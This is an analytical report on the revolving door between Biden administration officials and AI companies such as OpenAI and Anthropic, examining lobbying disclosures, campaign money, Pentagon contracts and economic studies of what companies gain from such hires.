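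She is useful to OpenAI partly because she can explain the Pentagon to sceptical researchers, whether or not she has access to military leaders. When staff objected to a new Pentagon deal in early 2026, she joined Sam Altman and the researcher Boaz Barak in trying to reassure them, according to The Information. ClearanceJobs reported that she had earlier told a conference that about half of the company's research team were not "U.S. persons" (roughly, citizens and permanent residents), and that this mixture made the work both powerful and complicated.

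There is good evidence that Mulligan works on government contracts and that her past prepared her for it. It is much harder to say what OpenAI would have lost without her. The company had decided to allow military work before it hired her, and that decision could explain both the hire and the contract. The contract came sixteen months after the hire. A new president had taken office by then, and the political appointees she had worked with under Biden were no longer there to help. Career officials may still have been there, but none of these accounts names one who helped.

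### Access in 2024 or a bet on 2028

OpenAI's four named hires all joined between February and August 2024, while Biden was president, so there was not yet a Democratic "return" to prepare for. The company had more immediate reasons to want them. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that by October 2024 the company was actively looking for military customers. On 24 October the White House published a memorandum on AI in national security, and OpenAI (2024) set out its own approach to the subject the same day. Former colleagues of Mulligan and Baker held many of the relevant posts.

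Cooling-off periods, which temporarily bar some former officials from contacting their old agency on behalf of others, could have limited that access at first. The new hires could still advise colleagues on whom to approach and how. The August hires may also have been a bet that the Democrats would stay in power, since Kamala Harris was by then their candidate and had a real chance of winning. A company that expected four more years of Democratic government would have found Baker, Dwyer and Schwartz very attractive.

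These four left in 2024, so one of the more sympathetic explanations, that Trump's cuts pushed them out, also cannot apply to them.

The moves to Anthropic with known dates look different. Kelly left government about two weeks after Trump's inauguration, and Chhabra joined the company later in 2025. Their closest political contacts had also just lost office. A company that wanted favours from the government that year would have done better to hire Republicans, and Anthropic did put former Trump officials on its advisory council. The Daily Beast presented Anthropic as a place where Biden's staff could keep fighting Trump, a reputation that would not help the company sell software to Trump's agencies.

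Anthropic's later hires fit a bet on the 2028 election better than OpenAI's do. But Anthropic was growing fast, and it may have hired Chhabra and Kelly simply because they had rare expertise and were available. Chhabra knew as much as almost anyone about export controls, on which Anthropic has strong views, and Kelly had led the main government body for testing AI models.

This pattern is based on six moves with known dates, while the Revolving Door Project counts 36 people at the two companies. Most of the other 18 people at OpenAI may have joined in 2025 or 2026, which would make the pattern look quite different. The researchers checked each person's work history, so they probably already have many of the dates. Adding a column of dates to the tracker would test their claim about hedging better than adding names.

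### The Lever's investigation

Henry Burke's article, published by The Lever on 1 April 2026, is the fullest account of OpenAI's national security hiring. The socialist magazine Jacobin reprinted it as *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?*. The article supports much of what Dardari wrote four months later, but not independently. The American Prospect's *Henry Burke* identifies him as a senior researcher at the Revolving Door Project. The facts are mostly names, posts and dates, which are easy enough to check, but the interpretation comes from the same organisation as Dardari's.

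Burke describes fourteen people who joined OpenAI as employees, advisers or directors from 2024 onwards. At least seven had served under Biden. Two others, Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn, had worked for Lindsey Graham, a hawkish Republican senator. OpenAI hired Rimkunas in April 2024 to lead its federal affairs team, and Dorn followed that autumn. They are the only two of the fourteen whom Burke describes as registered to lobby for the company. OpenAI was therefore already recruiting from both parties while Biden was president, and it gave some of its most overt lobbying work to Republicans. It has kept hiring from both parties' administrations, including Dean Ball from Trump's, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported. The company seems to be hedging by seeking friends in every government, with no special interest in Biden's people.

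The best-known name on Burke's list is Paul Nakasone, a retired four-star general who joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. He had run the NSA and the military's Cyber Command from 2018 until that year, under Trump and then Biden. OpenAI (2024) said he would bring experience in cybersecurity and gave him a seat on the board's safety and security committee. A writer for Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of military spending, saw the appointment as another example of the revolving door and suspected that OpenAI was using safety as cover for military ambitions. The article quoted Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance, calling the appointment a "willful, calculated betrayal" of everyone's rights.

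OpenAI may have appointed Nakasone for both his security expertise and his Pentagon connections. The company has valuable secrets that foreign spies would like to steal, and as a former head of the NSA, he knows a lot about stopping them. He is also very well placed to introduce the company to people at the Pentagon. His career record doesn't show how much each consideration mattered to the board.

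Burke also describes people from industry taking government roles. In the summer of 2025 the Army commissioned Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former head of research, as reserve officers to advise on technology. According to Burke, neither had to stay out of future contract discussions between OpenAI and the Pentagon. Weil kept his job at OpenAI, so a list of former officials who went into industry would miss this kind of influence.

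Burke goes beyond the career records once, to claim that the hiring "appeared to pay off" in early 2026. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use, OpenAI quickly signed a new contract. Burke credits Larson, the former Palantir deployment strategist, whom OpenAI hired in July 2025 to run its government business. Larson had also been a deputy head of the Pentagon's digital and AI office and an executive at the weapons company Anduril. Burke says the Pentagon contacted him when its talks with Anthropic began to fail.

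This is the closest anyone comes to linking a particular hire to a particular contract. Larson is not one of the people Dardari names, but he probably served in the digital and AI office under Biden, since it dates from 2022. Hvylya's *Altman swoops in on Pentagon contracts hours after Anthropic defies Hegseth*, drawing on reporting by The New Yorker, gives a competing account of the same deal. It quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying, "I called Sam [Altman], and he was willing to jump."

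Both accounts may be true, with Michael calling the chief executive and other officials calling Larson. Either way, the Pentagon approached OpenAI because it needed a replacement quickly. According to the article *Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon AI bro squad includes a former Uber executive*, a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration had also told the Defense Department to keep contracts with at least two leading AI companies cleared for classified work, and in January 2026 only Anthropic's model had that clearance. OpenAI was one of the few companies that could fill the gap. Larson may have made the deal faster or better for OpenAI, but he caused it only if the Pentagon would otherwise have gone elsewhere. That seems unlikely, since a senior official could call Altman directly.

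The earlier contracts are no easier to attribute to individual hires. The same article reports that the Pentagon signed separate agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic's award had the same maximum value as OpenAI's and came from the office where Larson had once been deputy, but he was not working for Anthropic. The company's announcement also says that its first national security deployments began more than a year earlier, which was before Chhabra or Kelly worked there. The obvious explanation is that the Pentagon wanted the best models and bought from the companies that made them. Former officials might still have influenced terms worth a lot of money, such as the price or the restrictions on use, but a list of people's jobs contains no information about those terms.

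Rules are harder still to trace to one person. If Congress keeps the export controls that Chhabra helped to design, he will have argued for that result, but so will many people who have never worked for an AI company. An Anthropic advertisement for a national security policy job lists designing policy proposals and leading discussions about them with outsiders among the duties, so the company wants its staff to influence policy. They succeed only if officials would otherwise have decided differently. Drafts of a rule, meeting records or a contract file might show whether they did, particularly if the terms changed after a former colleague got in touch. Druyun's case was unusually clear because she admitted in court that she had favoured Boeing.

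## Lobbying, campaign money and contracts

Few people confess to trading favours, as Druyun did, so most evidence of what AI companies want from government comes from public records. Dardari relies on lobbying reports, campaign donations and government contracts.

### What lobbying reports leave out

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists must report every three months how much it spent lobbying the federal government. It must also name the lobbyists, the subjects they raised and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. It does not have to name the officials they met or disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill.

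According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a person legally counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one "lobbying contact" for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Research and planning count towards the 20%, but someone who plans strategy and writes talking points while leaving the contacts to colleagues does not have to register, however many hours the work takes.

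A conversation counts as a lobbying contact only if the official holds a sufficiently senior or political position. This covers members of Congress and their staff, White House staff, heads of agencies, generals and Schedule C appointees, but not most career officials, even at the top of the civil service. A former official who now works for OpenAI could therefore discuss a purchase with a career manager at the Pentagon without making a lobbying contact. Conversations required by an existing contract are also exempt. People like Katrina Mulligan and Joel Meyer, who work on government business, could do much of their work within these exemptions.

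The spending total in a company's lobbying report must include the cost of any employee's time spent on lobbying, whether or not that employee is a registered lobbyist. If Sasha Baker's trips to Congress with OpenAI's engineers count as lobbying, OpenAI's total should include the cost of those trips even if the lobbying report doesn't name her.

Lobbying reports leave out some paid influence. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, the head of TurbineOne, which makes AI for the military, says he pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for help with messaging. The firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees. *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen, gives the example of Rich Glick, who chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission under Biden.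 His consulting firm now represents the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, in rule-making discussions at the company that runs the wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states. This work does not appear in lobbying data. Glick fits Dardari's argument better than most of the people the analysis names, because he works for the industry on the subject he used to regulate.

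### The lobbying totals

Dardari reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and paid outside firms $660,000, while Anthropic spent $3.53 million and paid outside firms $1.54 million. Apart from rounding, the $2.22 million and $3.53 million totals match other counts of the filings. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives $1 million for OpenAI and $1.6 million for Anthropic in the first quarter, and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $1.2 million and $1.97 million for the second.

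The outside fees are already part of those totals. U.S. House of Representatives guidance tells companies to report all their lobbying expenses, including payments to lobbying firms, even though the firms report the same money as income. Subtracting the fees leaves about $1.56 million that OpenAI spent on its own staff and other costs, and about $1.99 million for Anthropic. These figures are approximate because the companies file good-faith estimates and may choose to use the tax code's definition of lobbying. Dardari writes that the companies "spent" one sum and "paid" another, which could easily lead a reader to add the two. That would count the fees twice, giving $2.88 million for OpenAI and $5.07 million for Anthropic.

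A more recent figure seems to count some money twice. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports for those months total only $4.42 million. Most likely, POGO added the outside lobbying firms' income to the companies' totals, which already include it. If so, the true third-quarter figure is probably around $5.4 million. Spending still rose quickly, with POGO's total nearly 60% higher than a year earlier.

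The companies that hired the most former Biden officials are not the biggest spenders on lobbying. The table compares the Revolving Door Project's hiring counts with Issue One's lobbying figures for the second quarter and the first-quarter figures in Tech Oversight Project's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026). Dardari ranks Meta third in hires, so Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, must each have nine or fewer.

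| Company | Former Biden officials, August 2026 | Lobbying, January–March 2026 | Lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | 14 | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Meta | 9 | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet | 9 at most | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Nvidia | 9 at most | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |

Meta stayed ahead in the third quarter, spending $5.9 million on lobbying, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together reported for the first half of the year. Part of the difference is that Meta has run a large Washington office for years, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had no federal lobbyists four years ago and have had to build their policy teams from nothing.

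Most of the growth in lobbying came after Biden left office. Food & Water Watch's *AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026) compares Trump's first five quarters with Biden's last five and finds that OpenAI's spending nearly doubled, while Anthropic's rose by 494%. Anthropic's increase is less dramatic than it looks because, according to Issue One, the company only started lobbying in March 2024. The timing matters for Dardari's argument because the money was spent influencing a Republican administration and a Republican-controlled Congress, and Anthropic bought some of the help it needed from outside firms. According to Mehlman Consulting, it hired three of these firms at the end of 2025 and three more in 2026, including Ballard Partners, which has close ties to Trump.

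Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91. They counted anyone whose reports mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centers at least once, so a hospital's lobbyist who raised AI in one meeting counts the same as someone who works only on AI. The count also leaves out some lobbyists, such as those who wrote "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centers.

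Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. That total includes spending by some of the AI industry's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' music from AI developers, accounted for more than $1 million of it. A society of composers and music publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

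### What the companies want

Dardari's best example of a company resisting regulation comes from California, where a bill, AB 1064, would have limited children's access to AI chatbots unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of causing harm. Dardari says that two industry groups OpenAI works with, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, lobbied against the bill, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because of the industry's opposition. OpenAI then founded and funded a political committee to promote a compromise. Critics accused it of astroturfing, or disguising a corporate campaign as a popular one.

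This is some evidence of what OpenAI wanted, though trade groups do not always represent every member's view. It is not evidence about the former Biden officials, because a governor may veto a bill for several reasons and people who worked at the Pentagon or the Commerce Department have no obvious influence in Sacramento. Federal lobbying reports would not help, because they do not cover lobbying of state legislatures.

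Preemption matters more to Washington. Dardari writes that OpenAI has pushed for it aggressively, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* also lists Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the opponents of state regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that tries to stop states from regulating AI, after Republican senator Ted Cruz failed to get a similar measure through Congress. So the companies' biggest advance on preemption came from Trump, over whom Biden's former staff had little influence.

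The companies largely agree on data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for faster federal permits, according to Dardari, and Legis1 lists streamlined permitting among Anthropic's lobbying aims. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that Amazon lobbied on data centers and the electricity grid, and Oracle on power generation for AI. Data centers are also where the companies' wishes conflict most plainly with public opinion. In a Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. People who oppose one near their home may still accept faster permits elsewhere, but a Democratic president who wanted to slow construction would have good reason to ask what a former Anthropic or OpenAI employee thought about it.

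The companies disagree on safety rules. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Anthropic ramps up lobbying efforts as AI firms grapple with regulation* (2026) reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans, and that OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic also lobbies on AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic's lobbyists contacted the White House, the Commerce and Treasury departments and both houses of Congress in the second quarter of 2026.

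Anthropic may have selfish reasons for supporting regulation. In the New York Post story *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis said, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Some members of Congress share this suspicion. Even if they are right, Dardari's phrase "lax regulations" poorly describes what Anthropic wants. Each company wants rules that suit its business, so a president would need to look at a person's employer and subject before deciding that the person favoured weak regulation.

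Nvidia opposed the export controls that Anthropic supported. It raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times in 2025. Trump relaxed the ban on selling advanced chips to China that July and lifted it in December, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. This may be the most valuable decision any AI company has won from the government, since the ban had cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales. Huang's access to Trump seems more likely to explain the decision than anyone's service under Biden.

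### Campaign money

AI companies and their leaders spend far more on elections than on lobbying. Much of the money goes to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the industry gave more than $180 million to these committees and to groups that hide their donors before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Center wants much stricter limits on election spending, but most of the amounts in its total come from public records.

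The largest of the new committees, Leading the Future, had $125 million by February, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a major donor. The committee supports candidates of both parties who favour the industry. Meta has its own super PACs, with $65 million. Anthropic has given $40 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more regulation. If the Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total for the industry includes all of Anthropic's money, more than a fifth of that total went to Leading the Future's opponents.

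The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. Groups with ties to Anthropic spent about $10 million to help elect him, while Leading the Future attacked him. He lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher. Earle does not show that the attacks decided the result, but any candidate who wants to regulate AI now has to expect similar attacks. Such spending may affect Democratic AI policy long before the next president chooses any staff.

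The companies and their leaders also give to Republicans. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Bloomberg Government. That is more than eleven times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association in May. Dardari notes that attorneys general of both parties had been taking action against AI companies over harm to children and other users. Because some of the largest sums went to Trump's side, these gifts, like the hiring of Republicans, look more like an effort to win friends in both parties than preparation for Democrats to return to power.

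### The Defense Department agreements of 2025

On 16 June 2025 the Defense Department announced an agreement to pay OpenAI up to $200 million for prototypes of advanced AI for combat and office work. On 14 July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same limit. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made all four agreements. No company was guaranteed the full amount, and the department initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI.

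OpenAI has hired the most former Biden officials, so if they had been able to win their employers a bigger agreement, its ceiling should have been higher than xAI's. The two ceilings were equal, which suggests that the office set one figure for every leading developer it wanted to work with. Meta has nine former Biden officials and was not among the four, but it may not have sought an agreement.

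The comparison covers only four companies, and their contracts had identical ceilings, so there is no difference in the headline amount for the hires to explain. The hires could still have had a smaller effect, such as an earlier agreement or more money under the same ceiling. OpenAI did sign four weeks before the others. The counts date from August 2026, over a year after the awards, so they probably include some people who had not yet joined when the contracts were awarded. Musk, who owned xAI, had worked in Trump's government earlier in 2025, so his company had connections of a different kind.

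Palantir makes the link between hires and contracts look weaker still. It has the fewest former Biden officials of the four companies in Dardari's analysis, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* reports that it has received at least $1.4 billion from the Defense Department since 2008. Its military business began long before Biden took office. Palantir may have hired many people from other administrations, whom the tracker leaves out, but even then the number of Biden officials would be a poor guide to a company's success in selling to the government.

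The form of the agreements gives Dardari's suspicion more support, because it leaves officials a lot of discretion, which probably makes personal contacts more useful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were "other transaction" agreements, which the Pentagon can sign without following its standard contracting rules. Officials and companies can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the data. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can sign a production deal without holding another competition. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under Obama, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such agreements can be useful but are also the perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

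The same flexibility makes favouritism hard to detect. The Pentagon signed about 1,700 of these agreements in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. It sends Congress a yearly list but does not publish it, and the agreements do not appear in the main public database of government contracts. Its inspector general found that the Pentagon did not know how many agreements it had or what they were worth. In spring 2026, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others signed further agreements to put their AI on classified networks, again with few public details. The Bulletin does not name Anthropic among the companies that signed. Anthropic had broken with the Pentagon by then.

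Technology companies had publicly asked for wider use of these agreements for years. In 2023 Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with them. In 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's defense secretary, made them a preferred way to buy software. This change could be worth more to the industry than any of the $200 million agreements.

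### What would tie a result to a hire

These records are good evidence that AI companies have much to gain from government and work hard to get it. To connect that effort to the former Biden officials, researchers could begin by searching the lobbying reports for their names, which the Revolving Door Project already has. The law requires registered lobbyists to disclose senior and political government posts they held in the previous 20 years, so a match would show which former officials lobby, on what subjects and at which agencies. If very few names matched, the other officials' work must take some form other than registered lobbying. They could still be helping companies lobby, because the law lets strategists stay off the register.

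For hires who are not registered lobbyists, officials' calendars, visitor logs and emails would show who met whom. The case that a hire influenced a decision would be strongest if an agency had refused a company's request before the company hired the person, then granted it after that person met a former colleague.

The Pentagon agreements offer a better test, because four companies started with the same ceiling at nearly the same time. The Defense Department knows how much it has since paid each company, what terms each obtained and who negotiated for it. If OpenAI and Anthropic had done much better than Google and xAI before the dispute with Anthropic, that would be the first real sign that their hires helped. Researchers would still need to rule out that the Pentagon simply preferred their models, perhaps by checking how its technical staff had rated them.

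## Statistical studies of what companies gain

Economists who study the revolving door usually test two explanations for why companies hire former officials. Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, the company uses the job to reward favours the official did in office, so it benefits before the hire. Under the knowledge hypothesis, the company hires the official for their knowledge and contacts, so it benefits afterwards. Both can be true of the same person. Druyun's case was a quid pro quo, because Boeing got its inflated price while she still worked for the Air Force. Dardari does not accuse any of Biden's officials of that, and the analysis relies on a version of the knowledge hypothesis.

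In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) use "knowledge" to mean personal connections as well as technical expertise. The knowledge hypothesis therefore covers both a former official who saves everyone time by guiding a company through the bureaucracy and one who shows it how to game the system. Evidence for the hypothesis mainly suggests that companies are not paying for favours done in office. It doesn't settle the argument between the Revolving Door Project and people who defend such hires as "human capital".

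### Contracts before and after a hire

Emery and Faccio carried out the broadest test so far. They used 2000–2018 data from BoardEx, a commercial directory, to check whether 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies had worked at any of 187 federal agencies. In an average year, 51.8% of the companies had at least one former official in a top position, and 17.8% had someone who had made a direct transition, joining within two years of leaving the agency. Half of the people who made direct transitions did so in about five weeks or less. More of them came from the Defense Department than from any other agency, and the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff, ranked third. OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting from parts of the government where companies in many industries already recruit.

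Emery and Faccio then matched these careers to federal contract records in an event study. If an Army official joined a company in 2010, for example, they compared the company's chance of signing a contract with the Army in each year around 2010 with its chance in 2007 and earlier. They also used adjustments called fixed effects to remove the most obvious rival explanations: that the company always sells to that agency, that it is growing and selling more to everybody, or that the agency is buying more from the company's whole industry that year. These adjustments don't rule out something else that changed the company's dealings with that one agency at about the time of the hire.

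After a direct transition, the company's chance of getting a contract from the official's old agency in a given year was between 74.3% and 87.1% higher. The average chance was small, at 2.75%, even though Emery and Faccio counted only agencies that bought from the company's industry. The increase was 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points, which takes the chance to about 5%. If fifty companies each hired someone from an agency, roughly one more of them would have a contract with that agency in any one year.

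The table gives the changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks the figures that pass the usual 5% test for ruling out chance.

| Year relative to the hire | Joined within two years of leaving the agency | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| One year before | +2.1* | +0.3 |
| Year of the hire | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| One year after | +2.2* | +0.1 |
| Two years after | +2.4* | −0.6 |
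| Three or more years after | +2.0* | −0.8 |

Companies had no clear gain from hiring people who had left government more than two years earlier. Half of these people had been away for 14 years or more, so their contacts had moved on and their knowledge was out of date. This is good evidence that recent experience matters, since a company that just wanted distinguished former officials would hire them whether or not they had left recently.

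The direct transitions are harder to interpret because the chance of a contract had already risen by 2.1 percentage points in the year before the hire, nearly as much as it rose afterwards. A quid pro quo could explain that, but a company might also win a contract and then hire someone to help carry it out. Emery and Faccio favor the explanation that companies hire from an agency when they expect to do more business with it. If they are right, the companies would have won some of the later contracts without the hires.

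Emery and Faccio also compared the hiring companies with similar companies in the same industries that had made no direct hires. Here the rise before the hire shrank to 1.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, while the later rises were between 2.1 and 3.1 points. This pattern seems closer to what the knowledge hypothesis predicts. Companies in this group had an average 5.6% chance of a contract, so the later rises amount to increases of 38% to 56%, well short of a doubling. The gains also appeared at companies with different levels of profit and growth, which makes it less likely that officials were simply picking the most successful employers.

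Emery and Faccio found no clear fall in a company's contracts after a former official left. This result fits less well with the idea that the official was bringing in contracts, because the company should then lose some of them when that person leaves. The company may have learned what it needed by then, or the official may not have been responsible for the contracts.

Emery and Faccio looked separately at presidential appointees who moved to companies in the year after an election, because officials who expect to lose their posts have the most reason to please a future employer. They found no clear rise in contracts before these moves and took this as evidence against the quid pro quo hypothesis. But there were too few such people for a precise answer. The standard errors are at least 6 percentage points, about three times the size of the gain in the full sample. The estimated rise in the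 year before the move is 4.8 points, which may be noise, and there is no clear gain after the move either. The results are therefore least informative for this group, which is the one most like Biden's senior appointees.

### Higher prices after the contract is signed

Emery and Faccio's most worrying finding is that companies with a direct hire from the agency renegotiated 2.10% of their contracts to a higher price after winning them, compared with 0.86% for companies without one. Their price increases were also 24% larger, measured against the average for all renegotiated contracts.

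Companies might hire former officials to handle complicated work, which tends to cost more than planned. Emery and Faccio tested this explanation by separating fixed-price contracts, which agencies tend to use for simpler purchases, from contracts that reimburse a company's costs. The effect was concentrated in the fixed-price contracts, where complexity is less likely to explain it. In a separate summary of the research, they suggest that a company can bid low to win a contract and then ask for more money, and that someone who knows the agency's procedures and decision-makers would be very useful for this.

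They estimate the extra cost to the government from 2000 to 2018 at $27.5 billion, which they usually round to nearly $30 billion. They calculate that a higher chance of renegotiation and larger increases add about 3.4% to the average contract, and they apply that percentage to the $813 billion in contracts signed by companies with direct hires. The estimate is probably too high, though even half of it would be a lot of public money. It applies an average percentage per contract to every dollar, although their own results show that large contracts have much smaller percentage increases. It also assumes that the former officials caused the whole difference.

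For the AI companies, this makes the price an agency ends up paying at least as interesting as which company wins the contract. Dardari writes about former defense officials giving OpenAI an edge in winning contracts, but the equal $200 million ceilings of the 2025 contracts show no sign of one. An advantage of the kind Emery and Faccio found would appear later, in changes to the contract terms.

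### Connections when power changes hands

Contract records cannot separate the value of what a person knows from the value of whom they know, but lobbying revenue can. When a senator leaves Congress, a former aide who now lobbies loses a contact in office but still knows as much about policy. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that such lobbyists' revenue immediately fell by 24%. In a column on an earlier version of the research, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist and found that it lasted at least three years. The drop was sudden, which makes it unlikely that weak senators had simply employed weak aides.

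Lobbyists lost more revenue when the departing politician was more senior or sat on a powerful committee. LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* treats these findings as definitive evidence against lobbyists who say that clients pay mainly for expertise. That goes too far, because the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue. Some of that must have depended on other connections, but some may well have been payment for expertise. Draca (2012), in *The revolving door*, claims only that connections are part of a lobbyist's value. Draca also concedes that the research contains no direct evidence that clients get anything for their money, but thinks clients must believe they do.

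*Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) studied companies around the 1994 election, when the Republicans took both houses of Congress from the Democrats. It found that companies whose directors had connections to the Republicans then received significantly more in government contracts, while companies with Democratic connections received less. The differences were large and remained after adjusting for industry and other company characteristics. An earlier version, *Political Connections and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Rocholl, Goldman and So), reported the same pattern around the 2000 election. The 2000 election is a closer parallel to 2024, because the presidency changed party and executive agencies sign most contracts.

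Both findings imply that connections to Biden's appointees lost much of their value in January 2025. A company hiring mainly for contacts should then have preferred Republicans, or at least offered Democrats less. Goldman and colleagues' results also imply that a company with strong ties to the losing party can end up worse off than before. If AI companies kept recruiting former Biden officials, they must have valued something else, such as expertise or the chance that Democrats would return to power.

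These studies are less helpful for estimating the value of that prospect. A lobbyist whose senator has retired has usually lost the connection for good, whereas Biden's appointees may be back in office in January 2029. By then, a company that hired someone in early 2025 would have paid almost four years of salary for a connection that is worth much less if the Republicans win again. It could have waited for the election result before hiring, but the best people might have gone elsewhere, and Emery and Faccio's results suggest that someone who has been away from government for years is less useful to a new employer. Companies that hired soon after the person left government still had more contracts three or more years later. Hiring someone in the hope of a Democratic win in 2028 is therefore not foolish, but it makes more sense if the person is also useful in the meantime.

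Another difficulty is that officials who become lobbyists are not typical of those who leave government. *A foot out the door* (Bolton and McCrain, 2023) followed more than 15,000 political appointees and career officials who served under George W. Bush and Obama, and found that 692 became registered lobbyists, about 6.5% of those who left government. Experts, people of higher rank and former White House staff were more likely to do so. Clients would also value these people most, so a comparison of lobbyists' earnings that doesn't allow for who chooses to lobby can misjudge the value of connections. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues partly avoid the problem by following the same lobbyists before and after a senator leaves office. Nobody can yet do that for the AI hires, and if a company with many of them does well, the reason may be their ability rather than their connections.

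Lobbying seems to have attracted a much larger share of earlier officials than AI has of Biden's. Bolton and McCrain's figure for lobbying is 6.5%, while the hundred or so people in the tracker are perhaps 2% of the Biden officials who could have joined an AI company. The two figures cover different groups and periods.

### Share prices, risk and fines

Investors appear to value former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied financial companies that hired from regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2001 and 2015. On the day a company announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. The average rise was 0.8% when the hire was a director or one of the top three executives. Share prices did not rise in this way after other changes among the top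 three executives.

A higher share price is consistent with either hypothesis, since investors would welcome lenient treatment as much as better management. Shive and Forster therefore looked at what the companies did next. In the quarter after the hire, company-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average. The companies also relied less on debt and paid smaller dividends. Companies that employed former regulators were more likely to have an executive in charge of risk and a board committee to oversee it. None of this happened when the new executive came from an agency that did not regulate the company.

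Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators took less action or imposed lower fines in the two years before or after a hire. They could see only published cases, so they conclude that any quid pro quo "is not flagrant". They argue that companies hire former regulators to learn how to manage risk, sometimes because the regulator has told them to improve. However, in an earlier draft of their research, Emery and Faccio found that companies with a greater tendency to cheat received fewer fines after hiring former regulators, though other companies did not benefit on average.

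Shive and Forster provide the best evidence for the human capital view. The equivalent at an AI company would be better testing of its models after it hired someone like Elizabeth Kelly. But a bank's regulator can inspect its books and demand changes, whereas the institute Kelly ran had only voluntary agreements with AI developers, so an AI company would have been under less pressure to hire her to improve its testing.

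### Conduct in office

The strongest evidence that officials favour the companies they later join comes from a study of patent examiners. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million applications at the US Patent and Trademark Office to the examiners who decided them. Many examiners leave for law firms that file patent applications for inventors, often for better pay. The office allocates applications within each technical field more or less at random, so an examiner cannot easily help a firm by choosing to review its best applications.

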